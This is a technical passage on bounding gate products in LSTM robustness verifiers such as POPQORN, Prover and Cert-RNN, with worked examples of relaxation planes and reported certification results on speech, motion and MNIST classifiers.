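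LumiX's software documentation page *Bilinear Product Linearization* notes that the four inequalities describe the convex hull of the surface. No other linear inequality in $a$, $k$ and their product can tighten them if $a$ and $k$ can take any pair of values in the rectangle. Backward substitution cannot use all four because it replaces each product with a single plane. The verifier therefore has to choose one of the two lower planes or a weighted average of them, and likewise for the upper planes.

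The volume between the surface and the plane does not help the verifier choose between McCormick's two lower planes. In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate the volume between an upper and a lower plane as the area of the rectangle times the vertical gap at its centre. Both of McCormick's lower planes, and every average of them, have the same height at the centre. The verifier can therefore rotate its plane from one to the other without changing the volume, but the slopes it passes back to earlier time steps change considerably.

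Over several time steps, the cell state also contains longer products. After three steps, for example, one of its terms is $f^{(3)} f^{(2)} i^{(1)} g^{(1)}$, the first step's contribution after passing through two forget gates. The verifier bounds such a term two factors at a time. Luedtke, Namazifar and Linderoth (2010) show in *Some Results on the Strength of Relaxations of Multilinear Functions* that, for a single product of variables, this procedure gives the same relaxation as the convex hull if all the variables have ranges symmetric around zero. An LSTM does not meet that condition because its gates are always positive, so the pairwise bounds may be looser than the best bounds for the whole term, even if all its factors are independent.

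### The centred form in Cert-RNN-Pre

A zonotope encloses a nonlinear operation with a linear function plus or minus a constant, so the upper and lower planes must be parallel. McCormick's upper planes are not parallel to his lower ones. Du and colleagues obtain a parallel pair in Cert-RNN-Pre, the coarse version of Cert-RNN.

Their rule is easiest to understand when each factor is written as a midpoint plus a deviation. Let $\bar a$ and $\bar k$ be the midpoints of the two ranges, and let $\delta_a$ and $\delta_k$ be half their widths. Multiplying out gives

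$$ak = \bar k\, a + \bar a\, k - \bar a \bar k + (a - \bar a)(k - \bar k).$$

Everything except the last term is linear, and the last term lies between $-\delta_a \delta_k$ and $\delta_a \delta_k$. The enclosure is therefore

$$ak \in \bar k\, a + \bar a\, k - \bar a \bar k \pm \delta_a \delta_k.$$

Du and colleagues give the two constants as a minimum and a maximum over sums of corner products. Expanding those sums shows that the constants always equal $-\bar a \bar k - \delta_a\delta_k$ and $-\bar a \bar k + \delta_a\delta_k$, so the verifier can compute them without taking a minimum or maximum. The lower plane is the average of McCormick's two lower planes, and the upper plane the average of his two upper ones.

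No two parallel planes that enclose the surface can be closer together than those of the centred form. Du and colleagues prove this by going through nine cases for the slopes, but a shorter argument works. For any slopes $A$ and $B$, the sum of $R = ak - Aa - Bk$ at the corners $(l_a, l_k)$ and $(u_a, u_k)$ exceeds its sum at the other two corners by $(u_a - l_a)(u_k - l_k) = 4\delta_a\delta_k$, because the terms with $A$ and $B$ cancel. The average of $R$ over the first pair of corners is therefore $2\delta_a\delta_k$ higher than its average over the second. Two parallel planes that enclose the surface must be at least that far apart, and the centred form achieves this distance.

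In the example $\bar a = 0.5$, $\bar k = 0$, $\delta_a = 0.231$ and $\delta_k = 0.762$, so

$$\sigma(v)\tanh(z) \in 0.5\tanh(z) \pm 0.176.$$

At $z = 1$, the enclosure runs from $0.381 - 0.176 = 0.205$ to $0.381 + 0.176 = 0.557$. The product is $0.205$ at $v = -1$ and $0.557$ at $v = 1$, so the planes touch the surface at both corners. The overall range is $\pm 0.557$, the same as with intervals. But if a later layer subtracts $0.5\tanh(z)$, the linear part cancels and leaves $\pm 0.176$, which is the exact range.

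The bounds no longer depend on $v$ because the gate's coefficient, $\bar k$, is zero here. A larger $v$ raises the product when $\tanh(z)$ is positive and lowers it when $\tanh(z)$ is negative, so no single slope in $v$ works over the whole rectangle. McCormick's planes keep a slope of $0.762$ or $-0.762$ in the gate but leave a larger gap in one corner.

The centred form can also give a wider range than interval arithmetic. With the same gate and $k$ between $0.2$ and $0.8$, the product lies between $0.054$ and $0.585$, but the centred form gives a range from $-0.085$ to $0.585$, which doesn't show that the product is positive. As with pre-activations, a verifier can compute both ranges and keep the narrower one.

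If the gate and the other factor depend on the same frame, they may never reach some corners of the rectangle. Du and colleagues still replace the zonotope of possible pairs with its enclosing rectangle before computing the planes. The linear part of the result keeps the correlation between the factors, but the constant $\delta_a\delta_k$ covers every corner, including any that the factors cannot reach.

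### How the errors add up

The bound $0.5\tanh(z) \pm 0.176$ is linear in $\tanh(z)$ but not yet in $z$. As in the earlier single-input example, tanh lies within $0.082$ of the line $0.762z$. Substituting this line multiplies its error by $0.5$ and gives

$$\sigma(v)\tanh(z) \in 0.381z \pm (0.176 + 0.041) = 0.381z \pm 0.217.$$

The overall range has grown to $\pm 0.598$, although the product never goes beyond $\pm 0.557$.

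Each rule bounds its own error separately, so the combined bound adds the two maximum errors even though no single value of $z$ produces both. The multiplication error reaches its maximum of $0.176$ only at $z = \pm 1$, where the chord meets the tanh curve and its error is zero. The chord is furthest from the curve at about $z = \pm 0.53$, where the multiplication error is at most $0.113$ and the two errors total at most $0.154$.

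For general ranges, suppose parallel lines enclose the sigmoid to within $\eta_a$ of their centre line and the other factor to within $\eta_k$. The centred form multiplies these errors by its own coefficients, so the total error is

$$|\bar k|\,\eta_a + \bar a\,\eta_k + \delta_a\delta_k.$$

In the product of the forget gate and the old cell state, $\eta_k$ is zero because the verifier applies no new function to the old cell state. That product therefore has two new errors, while the products with a tanh have three. This probably explains why Du and colleagues say that the error triples after a sigmoid-tanh product and doubles after a sigmoid-identity product. They give no calculation for these factors, but the factors match the number of separate relaxations in each product, compared with a single relaxation of the whole product.

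The number of errors is a poor guide to their total size. Let $v$ range from $-1$ to $1$ as before, but let $z$ range from $0$ to $2$, so that all three errors are non-zero. The sigmoid contributes $0.003$, the tanh $0.071$ and the multiplication $0.111$. Multiplication accounts for about 60 per cent of the total, and the sigmoid for less than 2 per cent.

Multiplication accounts for an even larger share of the error when the input ranges are narrow. If $v$ and $z$ both lie between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, the multiplication error is $0.0025$, about 40 times the tanh error of about $0.00006$. When both inputs range over $\pm 1$, it is only about 4 times as large. Halving both widths divides the multiplication error by roughly four but, as in the two-step example, the tanh error by about eight. A better pair of lines for tanh can therefore help a verifier only a little when perturbations are small.

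One error can also enlarge another. The total of $0.217$ holds if the verifier calculates $\delta_a\delta_k$ from the exact ranges of the sigmoid and the tanh. If it takes the ranges from the enclosing lines instead, the tanh may reach $\pm 0.843$ and the sigmoid may deviate from $0.5$ by up to $0.238$. The multiplication error then rises from $0.176$ to $0.201$, and the total to $0.242$. Cert-RNN-Pre's rectangle encloses the zonotope, which suggests that its ranges come from the lines.

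The choice of lines makes a difference here as well. Du and colleagues give their lines the slope of the chord and move each one until it touches the curve, which is how the error of $0.082$ arises. They compare this with DeepZ, an earlier zonotope verifier, which takes the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends and draws its lines through the end points. For the same range, that rule gives $0.420z \pm 0.342$, with an error about four times as large. DeepZ's lines never leave the true range of tanh, however, while the lines in Cert-RNN do. The following table shows the effect on the product with both inputs between $-1$ and $1$:

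| Method | Enclosure of $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ | Overall range |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $0 \pm 0.557$ | $\pm 0.557$ |
| Centred form, exact tanh | $0.5\tanh(z) \pm 0.176$ | $\pm 0.557$ |
| Centred form, chord-slope lines, exact ranges | $0.381z \pm 0.217$ | $\pm 0.598$ |
| Centred form, chord-slope lines, ranges from the lines | $0.381z \pm 0.242$ | $\pm 0.622$ |
| Centred form, DeepZ lines | $0.210z \pm 0.347$ | $\pm 0.557$ |

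Chord-slope lines preserve more of the dependence on $z$, and DeepZ's lines give the narrower range. Which is better depends on whether later operations cancel the linear part. Du and colleagues measure accuracy by the size of the new error term, and by that measure their lines are better.

Relaxing each operation separately also adds more error terms to the zonotope. For a cell with 32 units, it adds 256 at every time step, whereas enclosing each product as one function of $v$ and $z$ would add only 96. The finer version of Cert-RNN encloses each product this way.

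### What a bounded gate does for the cell state

Because the forget and input gates stay between 0 and 1 and the candidate between $-1$ and $1$, each time step adds less than 1 to the cell state's magnitude. The cell state starts at zero, so its magnitude stays below $t$ after $t$ steps.

A proven upper limit on the forget gate gives a stronger result. If the gate never exceeds $F < 1$ and the input product stays within $\pm P$, then

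$$|c^{(t)}| \;\leq\; P\left(1 + F + F^2 + \dots + F^{t-1}\right) \;<\; \frac{P}{1 - F}.$$

When all gate and candidate pre-activations lie between $-1$ and $1$, $F$ is $0.731$ and $P$ is $0.557$, so the cell state stays between $-2.07$ and $2.07$ for any sequence length. If the forget gate can reach $0.99$, the same formula gives a range of almost $\pm 56$. Forget gates close to 1 let an LSTM remember over many time steps, so the bound is loosest for the networks that use their memory most.

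A small magnitude also does not guarantee a narrow range. Suppose the old cell state lies between $4$ and $5$ and the forget gate between $0.7$ and $0.9$. Their product lies between $2.8$ and $4.5$. Every possible value has become smaller, yet the width of the range has risen from $1$ to $1.7$. For a positive cell state with range $[l_c, u_c]$ and a gate with range $[l_f, u_f]$, the new width is

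$$u_f u_c - l_f l_c = u_f\,(u_c - l_c) + l_c\,(u_f - l_f).$$

The gate shrinks the cell state's existing uncertainty but adds its own, multiplied by the size of the cell state. Even a cell state known to be exactly $5$ would have a width of $1$ after this gate. The second term vanishes only when the range of the cell state includes zero, and the product is then never wider than the old range.

The centred form behaves similarly. Its coefficient for the old cell state is the midpoint of the forget gate's range, which is below 1, so errors from earlier steps shrink. Its coefficient for the gate is the midpoint of the cell state's range, which can be well above 1, so a large cell state magnifies any error in the gate's enclosure.

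Relaxation can even push a forget gate's upper bound above 1. If the gate's pre-activation lies between $-1$ and $5$, the sigmoid is at most $0.993$, but the upper of the two parallel chord-slope lines reaches $1.24$ at the right-hand end. A verifier that takes the gate's range from these lines may multiply the bounds on the cell state by more than 1 at every step, in which case the formula $P/(1-F)$ no longer applies. Keeping the sigmoid's exact interval alongside the lines restores the limit of 1 when computing ranges, but the planes used in substitution can still exceed it.

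The final tanh and the output gate keep the true hidden state between $-1$ and $1$ however wide the cell state's range becomes, so the interval bounds on the hidden state cannot grow without limit. They can still become too loose to be useful, because once a hidden unit's interval approaches $(-1, 1)$, it provides almost no information about the frames, and the gates at the next time step receive nearly the widest range of inputs that their weights allow.

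## Bounding sigmoid times tanh as one function

With $v$ and $z$ both between $-1$ and $1$, separate rules enclosed $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ within $0.381z \pm 0.217$. The $\pm 0.217$ slack is the sum of two errors that no single input produces together. A verifier can avoid this by fitting planes directly to the surface $f(v,z) = \sigma(v)\tanh(z)$.

A plane $Av + Bz + C$ has two slopes and an offset. Once the slopes are fixed, the tightest valid offsets follow:

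$$C_L = \min_{(v,z)}\left(f(v,z) - Av - Bz\right), \qquad C_U = \max_{(v,z)}\left(f(v,z) - Av - Bz\right),$$

where $(v,z)$ ranges over the rectangle. Any slopes will therefore give a sound enclosure, provided the verifier can find these extremes or safely overestimate them. A poor choice of slopes only makes the enclosure looser.

Joint planes can remove only part of the slack. An upper plane's height at the centre of the rectangle is the average of its heights at two opposite corners, and at each corner it must be at least as high as the surface. In the example, the surface has heights $0.557$ and $-0.205$ at the corners $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, so the upper plane is at least $0.176$ high at the centre. By symmetry, the lower plane is at most $-0.176$ there. This $0.176$ is the multiplication error $\delta_a\delta_k$ from the centred form, and no pair of planes can avoid it. Joint planes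 can remove at most the other $0.041$, which came from the curvature of tanh. If both inputs range over only $\pm 0.1$, joint planes reduce the slack from $0.00255$ to $0.00249$, a reduction of less than 3 per cent.

### Gradient descent for every plane

Ko and colleagues choose each plane by solving a constrained optimisation problem with gradient descent. The unknowns are the plane's two slopes and its offset, and the constraint keeps an upper plane above the surface, or a lower plane below it, over the whole rectangle. They treat $\sigma(v)z$ the same way. The upper and lower planes have separate coefficients, so they need not be parallel.

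The constraint is the hard part because it requires infinitely many inequalities to hold, one for each point of the rectangle. A plane that violates even one of them gives an unsound bound, whereas stopping gradient descent early at a plane that satisfies them all only gives a looser bound.

The number of searches is also large. A cell with 32 hidden units needs 192 planes per time step, or 2,688 planes for 14 frames, at every trial radius. Du and colleagues compare this to training a new model to approximate the planes. Ryou and colleagues object that the procedure is not guaranteed to converge or to find the best plane.

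The planes POPQORN uses in practice have slopes in both variables, and backward substitution through those slopes keeps part of the correlation between the variables. Du and colleagues also say that POPQORN uses interval arithmetic and so loses this correlation, which is misleading. Ko and colleagues do use constant planes to show that valid planes exist, and they include constant bounds in a supplementary comparison of bounding techniques.

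### Sampling, then shifting

Prover replaces the gradient search with a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves exactly. For a lower plane, Ryou and colleagues want to minimise the volume between the surface and the plane,

$$\min_{A,B,C} \iint \left(f(v,z) - Av - Bz - C\right) dv\,dz,$$

subject to the plane lying on or below the surface everywhere. As with McCormick's planes, only the plane's height at the centre affects this volume, so the best lower plane is the valid one that is highest there.

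To make the problem finite, Prover samples random points from the rectangle (100 in the experiments), replaces the integral with a sum over them, and enforces the constraint only at those points. This gives a linear program with three unknowns. The resulting plane may rise above the surface between the samples, so Prover then finds the largest violation and lowers the plane by that amount.

The shift makes the bound sound only if Prover finds the true minimum of $F = f - Av - Bz - C$. An earlier verifier for image classifiers under geometric perturbations used the same sampling idea, but it needed an expensive branch-and-bound search for the offset. For an LSTM, Ryou and colleagues can list every point where the minimum could occur. A smooth function on a rectangle reaches its minimum at a corner, at a point on an edge where the derivative along that edge is zero, or at an interior point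 where both derivatives are zero. With $s = \sigma(v)$ and $t = \tanh(z)$, the conditions are:

| Location | Condition |
|---|---|
| Edge with $v$ fixed | $1 - t^2 = B/s$ |
| Edge with $z$ fixed | $s(1-s) = A/t$ |
| Interior | both, which combine into $s(1-s)^2(s-B) = A^2$ |

The last equation is a quartic in $s$, so it has at most four roots. Prover evaluates $F$ at the roots inside the rectangle and at the four corners, and takes the smallest value.

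Suppose Prover had sampled only the four corners in the running example and obtained the lower plane $0.381z - 0.176$. This plane touches the surface at $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ and lies below it at the other two corners. On the edge $v = 1$, the condition becomes $1 - t^2 = 0.381/0.731$, which gives $z = \pm 0.85$. The largest violation among the candidate points is at $z = -0.85$, where the surface is $0.0056$ below the plane. Lowering the plane by that amount gives the sound bound $0.381z - 0.182$.

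The other gate product, $\sigma(v)z$, is simpler. On an edge with $v$ fixed, it is linear in $z$, so the only candidates there are the edge's endpoints. The Hessian determinant of the product is $-(\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v)))^2$, which is always negative, so any interior stationary point is a saddle and cannot be the minimum. That leaves only the corners and the two edges with $z$ fixed to check.

With more samples, the volume approaches the smallest possible volume with high probability. The best plane itself may not be unique. In the running example, every lower plane of the form

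$$Av + (A + 0.381)z - 0.176, \qquad -0.150 \leq A \leq -0.074,$$

is valid and has the same height at the centre. The volume criterion cannot choose between them, just as it could not choose between McCormick's planes, and the plane that Prover returns depends on the samples and the solver.

### Planes chosen for the property

Ryou and colleagues show why this choice matters with the small LSTM cell mentioned earlier, whose second output exceeds its first by at least $0.10$ for every input $x$ between $-1.2$ and $1.2$. All four pre-activations are $x$ in the first unit and $0.5x + 1$ in the second. The cell starts with no memory, so there is no forget product, and each unit computes

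$$c = \sigma(i)\tanh(g), \qquad h = \sigma(o)\tanh(c),$$

where $i$, $g$ and $o$ stand for the pre-activations.

To bound $h_2$, Prover needs a rectangle for $o_2$ and $c_2$. The range of $o_2$ is exactly $0.4$ to $1.6$. The paper gives $-0.79$ to $0.62$ for $c_2$, which must be a misprint, because the published lower plane would be well above the surface at $o_2 = 1.6$ and $c_2 = -0.79$. The planes fit a $c_2$ range of about $0.23$ to $0.79$.

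The linear program and the shift give these bounds for the two outputs:

$$h_2 \geq 0.04\,o_2 + 0.46\,c_2 + 0.01, \qquad h_1 \leq -0.09\,o_1 + 0.66\,c_1 + 0.14.$$

For the cell states, the corresponding planes are

$$c_2 \geq 0.07\,i_2 + 0.27\,g_2 + 0.09, \qquad c_1 \leq -0.04\,i_1 + 0.38\,g_1 + 0.25.$$

Subtracting the bound on $h_1$ from the bound on $h_2$ and substituting for the cell states leaves only pre-activations, all of which are linear in $x$. Collecting the rounded coefficients gives

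$$h_2 - h_1 \geq -0.036x - 0.057,$$

which falls to $-0.10$ at $x = 1.2$. Ryou and colleagues report $-0.11$, a difference that rounding can explain. In either case the bound is negative, so the proof fails even though every plane has the smallest possible volume.

Prover then looks for alternatives. It cuts the rectangle along one diagonal and then along the other, which gives four overlapping triangles. Sampling from each triangle, as well as from the whole rectangle, produces five candidate planes, and the shift makes each of them valid over the whole rectangle. For the lower bound on $h_2$, the five candidates include only two different planes:

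| Sampled region | Lower plane for $h_2$ | Where it is loosest |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rectangle and two triangles | $0.04\,o_2 + 0.46\,c_2 + 0.01$ | $o_2$ and $c_2$ both at their maximum |
| The other two triangles | $0.13\,o_2 + 0.63\,c_2 - 0.17$ | $o_2$ and $c_2$ both at their minimum |

Each plane comes close to the surface at three corners and lies about $0.11$ below it at the fourth. Both are about $0.28$ high at the centre, so their volumes are nearly equal. They still perform very differently on this property, because the failed bound was lowest at $x = 1.2$, where $o_2$ and $c_2$ both reach their largest values and the original plane is loosest.

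A weighted average of valid lower planes is itself a valid lower plane if no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. Prover can therefore search over the weights without any risk to soundness. In the example it gives 31 per cent of the weight to the original plane and 69 per cent to the alternative. The result is

$$h_2 \geq 0.10\,o_2 + 0.58\,c_2 - 0.11.$$

With similar adjustments to the other planes, Prover obtains $h_2 - h_1 \geq 0.01$, which proves the property.

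In a full network, each gate product has one set of five weights for its lower plane and another for its upper plane. Prover starts from random numbers and applies the softmax function to turn them into positive weights that sum to 1. It substitutes backwards to compute a lower bound on the correct class's score minus a wrong class's score, then uses the gradient of that bound to adjust the weights and raise it. It stops once the bound is positive or after a set number of rounds, 100 in the experiments. It repeats the search for every wrong class, so the same product can have different planes in different parts of the proof.

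POPQORN uses gradient descent to search for each plane separately, without taking into account the property to be proved. Prover obtains its candidate planes without gradients, then uses gradient descent to run one search over all the weights for each wrong class. Every step of that search produces a sound bound. Ryou and colleagues note that earlier verifiers had tuned the lower bound of the ReLU by gradient descent. Unlike a ReLU, which has one input and obvious candidate lines, a gate product has two inputs and needs the sampling step to supply candidates.

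### Parallel planes in closed form

Cert-RNN needs no search over planes. Because it encloses values in a zonotope, the upper and lower planes must be parallel, and the enclosure has the form

$$f(v,z) \in Av + Bz + \frac{C_L + C_U}{2} + \frac{C_U - C_L}{2}\,e_{\text{new}}.$$

Du and colleagues aim to minimise the coefficient of the new error term, which is half the gap between the planes. Their published formula and their worked example for a small vanilla network both omit the constant $(C_L + C_U)/2$. The example bounds a class score between $0.988$ and $1.370$, which excludes the unperturbed input's score of $\tanh(3) + 1 = 1.995$. Restoring the constant gives a range of $1.762$ to $2.143$, and the example's conclusion that the network is robust still holds. In the running example, the constant is zero by symmetry.

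The chord-slope rule for a single tanh also has a closed form. If the chord has slope $a$, the two lines touch the curve at $\pm\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-a}$. If one of these points lies outside the range, that line passes through the nearer end of the curve instead. For $z$ between $0$ and $2$, the slope is $0.482$ and the points are $\pm 0.907$. The upper line touches the curve at $0.907$ and the lower line passes through the origin, so half the gap between them is $0.141$, compared with $0.411$ under DeepZ's rule.

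The rule for $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ depends on whether each variable's range is positive, negative or spans zero, which gives nine cases. Symmetry takes care of several of them. When both ranges are positive, the slopes are the averages of the surface's slopes along opposite edges:

$$
\begin{aligned}
A &= \frac{(\sigma(u_v) - \sigma(l_v))(\tanh(u_z) + \tanh(l_z))}{2(u_v - l_v)},\\
B &= \frac{(\sigma(u_v) + \sigma(l_v))(\tanh(u_z) - \tanh(l_z))}{2(u_z - l_z)}.
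\end{aligned}
$$

The centred form gives the same slopes after chord-slope relaxation of the sigmoid and the tanh. The joint rule improves only the offsets, which it computes from the surface itself.

When both ranges span zero, as in the running example, Du and colleagues set the gate's slope $A$ to zero. The upper plane $Bz + C_U$ then has to lie above the largest product that each value of $z$ allows. Since the sigmoid is always positive, that product is $\sigma(u_v)\tanh(z)$ for positive $z$ and $\sigma(l_v)\tanh(z)$ for negative $z$. Plotted against $z$, it is a curve with a kink at zero, and the plane becomes a line above that curve. The smallest products form a similar curve with $u_v$ and $l_v$ exchanged. For $B$ the rule takes the smaller of the slopes of the chords of these two curves:

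$$B = \min\left\{\frac{f(u_v,u_z) - f(l_v,l_z)}{u_z - l_z},\; \frac{f(l_v,u_z) - f(u_v,l_z)}{u_z - l_z}\right\}.$$

Because $B$ is no steeper than the chord of the upper curve, a line of this slope that clears the right end also clears the left end. For negative $z$ the curve is convex, so the line clears that whole stretch if it clears the left end and zero. Only positive $z$ remains, where the offset is

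$$C_U = \max_{0 \leq z \leq u_z}\left(\sigma(u_v)\tanh(z) - Bz\right).$$

The maximum is at the point where $\tanh^2(z) = 1 - B/\sigma(u_v)$, or at $u_z$ if that point lies beyond the range. The same argument, with a minimum in place of the maximum, gives $C_L$.

In the running example both chords have a slope of $0.381$. The line touches the curve at $z = 0.852$, where

$$C_U = 0.731 \times 0.692 - 0.381 \times 0.852 = 0.182,$$

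and $C_L$ is $-0.182$. The joint rule therefore has the same slope as the separate rules but reduces the slack from $0.217$ to $0.182$. Its lower plane is the one that the shift produced in the Prover example. A slightly steeper slope of $0.384$ would reduce the slack to $0.179$, the smallest possible for parallel planes here. So the published rule comes close to the minimum, but does not quite reach it.

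For $\sigma(v)z$, there are three cases, depending on the sign of $z$. The product is linear in $z$, so a plane valid on the edges $z = l_z$ and $z = u_z$ is valid everywhere between them. If the range of $z$ spans zero, the slope in $v$ is again zero, and the slope in $z$ is the smaller of two chord slopes. In the example this gives $0.5z \pm 0.231$. The separate rules give the same bounds because they multiply the sigmoid's error by the midpoint of $z$, which is zero.

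For positive $z$, the published slopes contain tanh terms, although this product has no tanh. These terms seem to have been copied from the rule for the other product. The error does not necessarily make the bounds unsound, because the offsets are chosen afterwards to make the planes valid, but unsuitable slopes would make the bounds looser.

### When the joint rule loses

Setting the gate's slope to zero works well in the running example because the range of $z$ is symmetric around zero. Suppose instead that $z$ lies between $-0.2$ and $1$, with $v$ still between $-1$ and $1$. Now $\tanh(z)$ is mostly positive, so a larger gate value usually raises the product, and a plane with no slope in $v$ cannot follow it. The results are:

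| Enclosure | Slope in $v$ | Slope in $z$ | Half the gap | Output range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules, exact ranges | 0.065 | 0.400 | 0.138 | $-0.277$ to $0.609$ |
| Joint rule as published | 0 | 0.291 | 0.176 | $-0.144$ to $0.557$ |
| Joint planes with the separate rules' slopes | 0.065 | 0.400 | 0.115 | $-0.275$ to $0.565$ |

The coarse rule beats the fine one here on the measure that Du and colleagues set out to minimise. It would still win if it took its ranges from the enclosing lines, with a slack of about $0.154$. The fine rule's weakness is its choice of slopes, because joint planes with the slopes of the separate rules have the smallest gap of all.

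Yet the published joint rule gives the exact output range, while both other enclosures give wider ranges. Du and colleagues concede in their discussion of limitations that minimising the coefficient of the new error term may not give the tightest bounds, because the best enclosure would be the one whose output zonotope has the smallest range.

### Free planes and the final bound

POPQORN and Prover can use planes that are not parallel, because backward substitution handles upper and lower bounds separately. Among the lower planes of smallest volume in the running example, take the one with $A = -0.1$. Together with its mirror image it gives

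$$-0.1v + 0.281z - 0.176 \;\leq\; \sigma(v)\tanh(z) \;\leq\; 0.1v + 0.281z + 0.176.$$

The vertical distance between these planes is $0.352 + 0.2v$. It shrinks to $0.152$ at $v = -1$, where the gate is nearly closed and the product can vary little, and grows to $0.552$ at $v = 1$. Cert-RNN's planes are $0.363$ apart everywhere. Free planes can thus be closer together where the gate value is small, which is impossible with a single new error term whose coefficient is constant.

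A smaller volume does not guarantee a tighter final bound, however. The table shows upper bounds on three quantities that a later layer might compute from the product:

| Quantity | True maximum | Separate rules | Cert-RNN's joint planes | Free planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0.557 | 0.598 | 0.562 | 0.557 |
| $f - 0.381z$ | 0.182 | 0.217 | 0.182 | 0.376 |
| $f - 0.1v - 0.281z$ | 0.176 | 0.417 | 0.382 | 0.176 |

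The free planes give the exact maximum in two rows. In the second row they do much worse than the joint planes, and worse even than the separate rules, despite having the smallest volume. A plane gives an exact bound when the later layer subtracts the plane's slopes, because only the offset is left. If the later layer subtracts different slopes, the difference between the two sets of slopes adds to the bound.

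A verifier that keeps several valid planes for each product can choose the best one for each row. Prover does something similar by weighting its candidates, but it can produce only averages of the five planes it has sampled. POPQORN and Cert-RNN do not adapt their planes to the property. Each chooses planes for a single product by a fixed rule or objective, without accounting for how later time steps will combine that product with other quantities.

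Choosing the best planes for the whole network is much harder than choosing them for one product. During backward substitution, slopes from successive time steps multiply, so the final bound contains products of the weights that Prover optimises. In general this makes the problem non-convex, and gradient descent may settle on suboptimal weights. The candidate planes may therefore be tight enough to prove the property even when the search fails.

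## What the verifiers measured on trained networks

Better planes for a single gate product need not give a tighter final bound, so researchers had to test them on trained networks. They reported either the average certified radius or the share of inputs that a verifier could prove robust at a fixed perturbation size. The studies of POPQORN, Prover and Cert-RNN used different networks, tasks and adversaries:

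| Verifier | Tasks | Frames the adversary may change | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPQORN | Images, pen strokes, questions | All at once for images, one at a time otherwise | Certified radius |
| Prover | Speech, images, motion | All at once, except in the comparison with POPQORN | Share of 100 inputs certified |
| Cert-RNN | Images, film reviews, toxic comments, web addresses | One at a time, with an extra all-frame test on images | Certified radius, averaged over 1,000 inputs |

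### POPQORN on sliced images

Ko and colleagues trained seven vanilla networks and five LSTMs on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They cut each image into 4, 7 or 14 frames and used 32, 64 or 128 hidden units. They let the adversary change every frame, each within its own ball, and computed certified radii for the maximum norm, the Euclidean norm and the $\ell_1$ norm, which limits the sum of the absolute changes.

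The researchers compared each certified radius with an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example and with an estimate of that distance. The upper bound came from an adapted version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to look for small adversarial perturbations. The estimate came from CLEVER-RNN, which divides the gap between two class scores by a sampled estimate of how fast the gap can shrink as the input changes.

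For the LSTM with 4 frames and 32 units, the average certified radius in the maximum norm was 0.0202, the CLEVER-RNN estimate was 0.0765 and the attack distance was 0.2546. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so the certified radius is about 5 of the 255 grey levels and the attack distance is about 65. The true average distance lies between the certified radius and the attack distance, and the gap between these two is wider for longer sequences.

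Ko and colleagues describe the estimates as similar to the attack results but note that they carry no guarantee. The lack of a guarantee matters in their $\ell_1$ results, where the average estimate is larger than the average attack distance on five of the 12 networks, for example 2.488 against 2.004 for the LSTM with 14 frames. If both averages cover the same images, the estimate must be too high for some of them, because the attack found an adversarial example closer to the input than the estimate.

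The proofs took a lot of computation. The running times given earlier amount to nearly 4 processor-minutes per sample for LSTMs with 4 frames and about 23 for those with 14.

### Prover on speech, motion and images

Ryou and colleagues tested two versions of Prover. Prover (LP) uses the single plane of smallest volume that its linear program finds, and Prover (OPT) tunes a weighted average of five planes for each property. Their percentages are shares of the first 100 inputs that the network classified correctly.

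Speech classifiers usually receive preprocessed audio rather than the raw sound wave, so the verifier has to track the perturbation through the preprocessing too. The preprocessing cuts the wave into frames, applies a Fourier transform, squares the results, adds up the energy in 10 frequency bands and takes logarithms. Prover handles the linear steps exactly and bounds the square and the logarithm above and below with lines. The logarithm requires a positive input, so Prover uses a small threshold to keep the lower line for the square positive.

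The digit classifier had two stacked LSTM layers of 32 units each, with the first passing its hidden states to the second as a new sequence. The network was 83.6 per cent accurate on recordings that averaged 14.7 frames. Prover (LP) certified 86 per cent of inputs at $-90$ dB and 70 per cent at $-80$ dB. When Ryou and colleagues replaced the lines for the square and the logarithm with intervals, the shares fell to 61 and 20 per cent. The LSTM and its bounding method were the same in both runs, so the whole drop came from the preprocessing. At $-70$ dB, Prover (OPT) certified twice as many inputs as Prover (LP).

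A second classifier, with two stacked layers of 50 units, distinguished 35 spoken words with 80 per cent accuracy. Prover (OPT) certified 75 per cent of the correctly classified recordings at $-110$ dB and 46 per cent at $-100$ dB. Counting the misclassified recordings, certified accuracy at $-100$ dB is about 37 per cent. This task is harder partly because the verifier must rule out 34 wrong classes instead of 9.

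A perturbation at $-80$ dB changes each sample by at most one ten-thousandth of the signal's peak, and one at $-100$ dB by at most one hundred-thousandth. In a recording stored as 16-bit integers, the peak is at most 32,768 steps, so a change at $-100$ dB is no more than a third of one step. The proofs for the 35-word classifier therefore cover only changes too small to store in such a file. The digit classifier's limit of $-70$ dB allows changes of up to about 10 steps.

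The largest network had four stacked layers of 256 units, or 3,072 gate products per time step, and classified six human activities from motion-sensor recordings with 88 per cent accuracy. Prover (OPT) certified more inputs than Prover (LP) at every perturbation size. It took less time than on the speech classifiers because it had only five wrong classes to rule out.

On MNIST, Ryou and colleagues fixed the maximum-norm radius at 0.01, let the adversary change every frame and varied the size of the network:

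| Frames | Hidden units | Stacked layers | Certified by LP | Certified by OPT | OPT time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 92% | 93% | 27.0 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 |

Tuning the planes makes almost no difference with one layer and 4 frames, but it raises the certified share by 30 percentage points with three layers. Ryou and colleagues suggest that a deeper network gives the optimiser more weights to adjust, and so more combinations that might prove the property. The gain also grows with the perturbation. On the two-layer network at a radius of 0.013, Prover (LP) certifies 39 per cent of inputs and Prover (OPT) certifies 89 per cent. These gaps are between two methods on the same network, so they are better evidence than the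 small rise from 91 to 95 per cent between networks with different numbers of layers.

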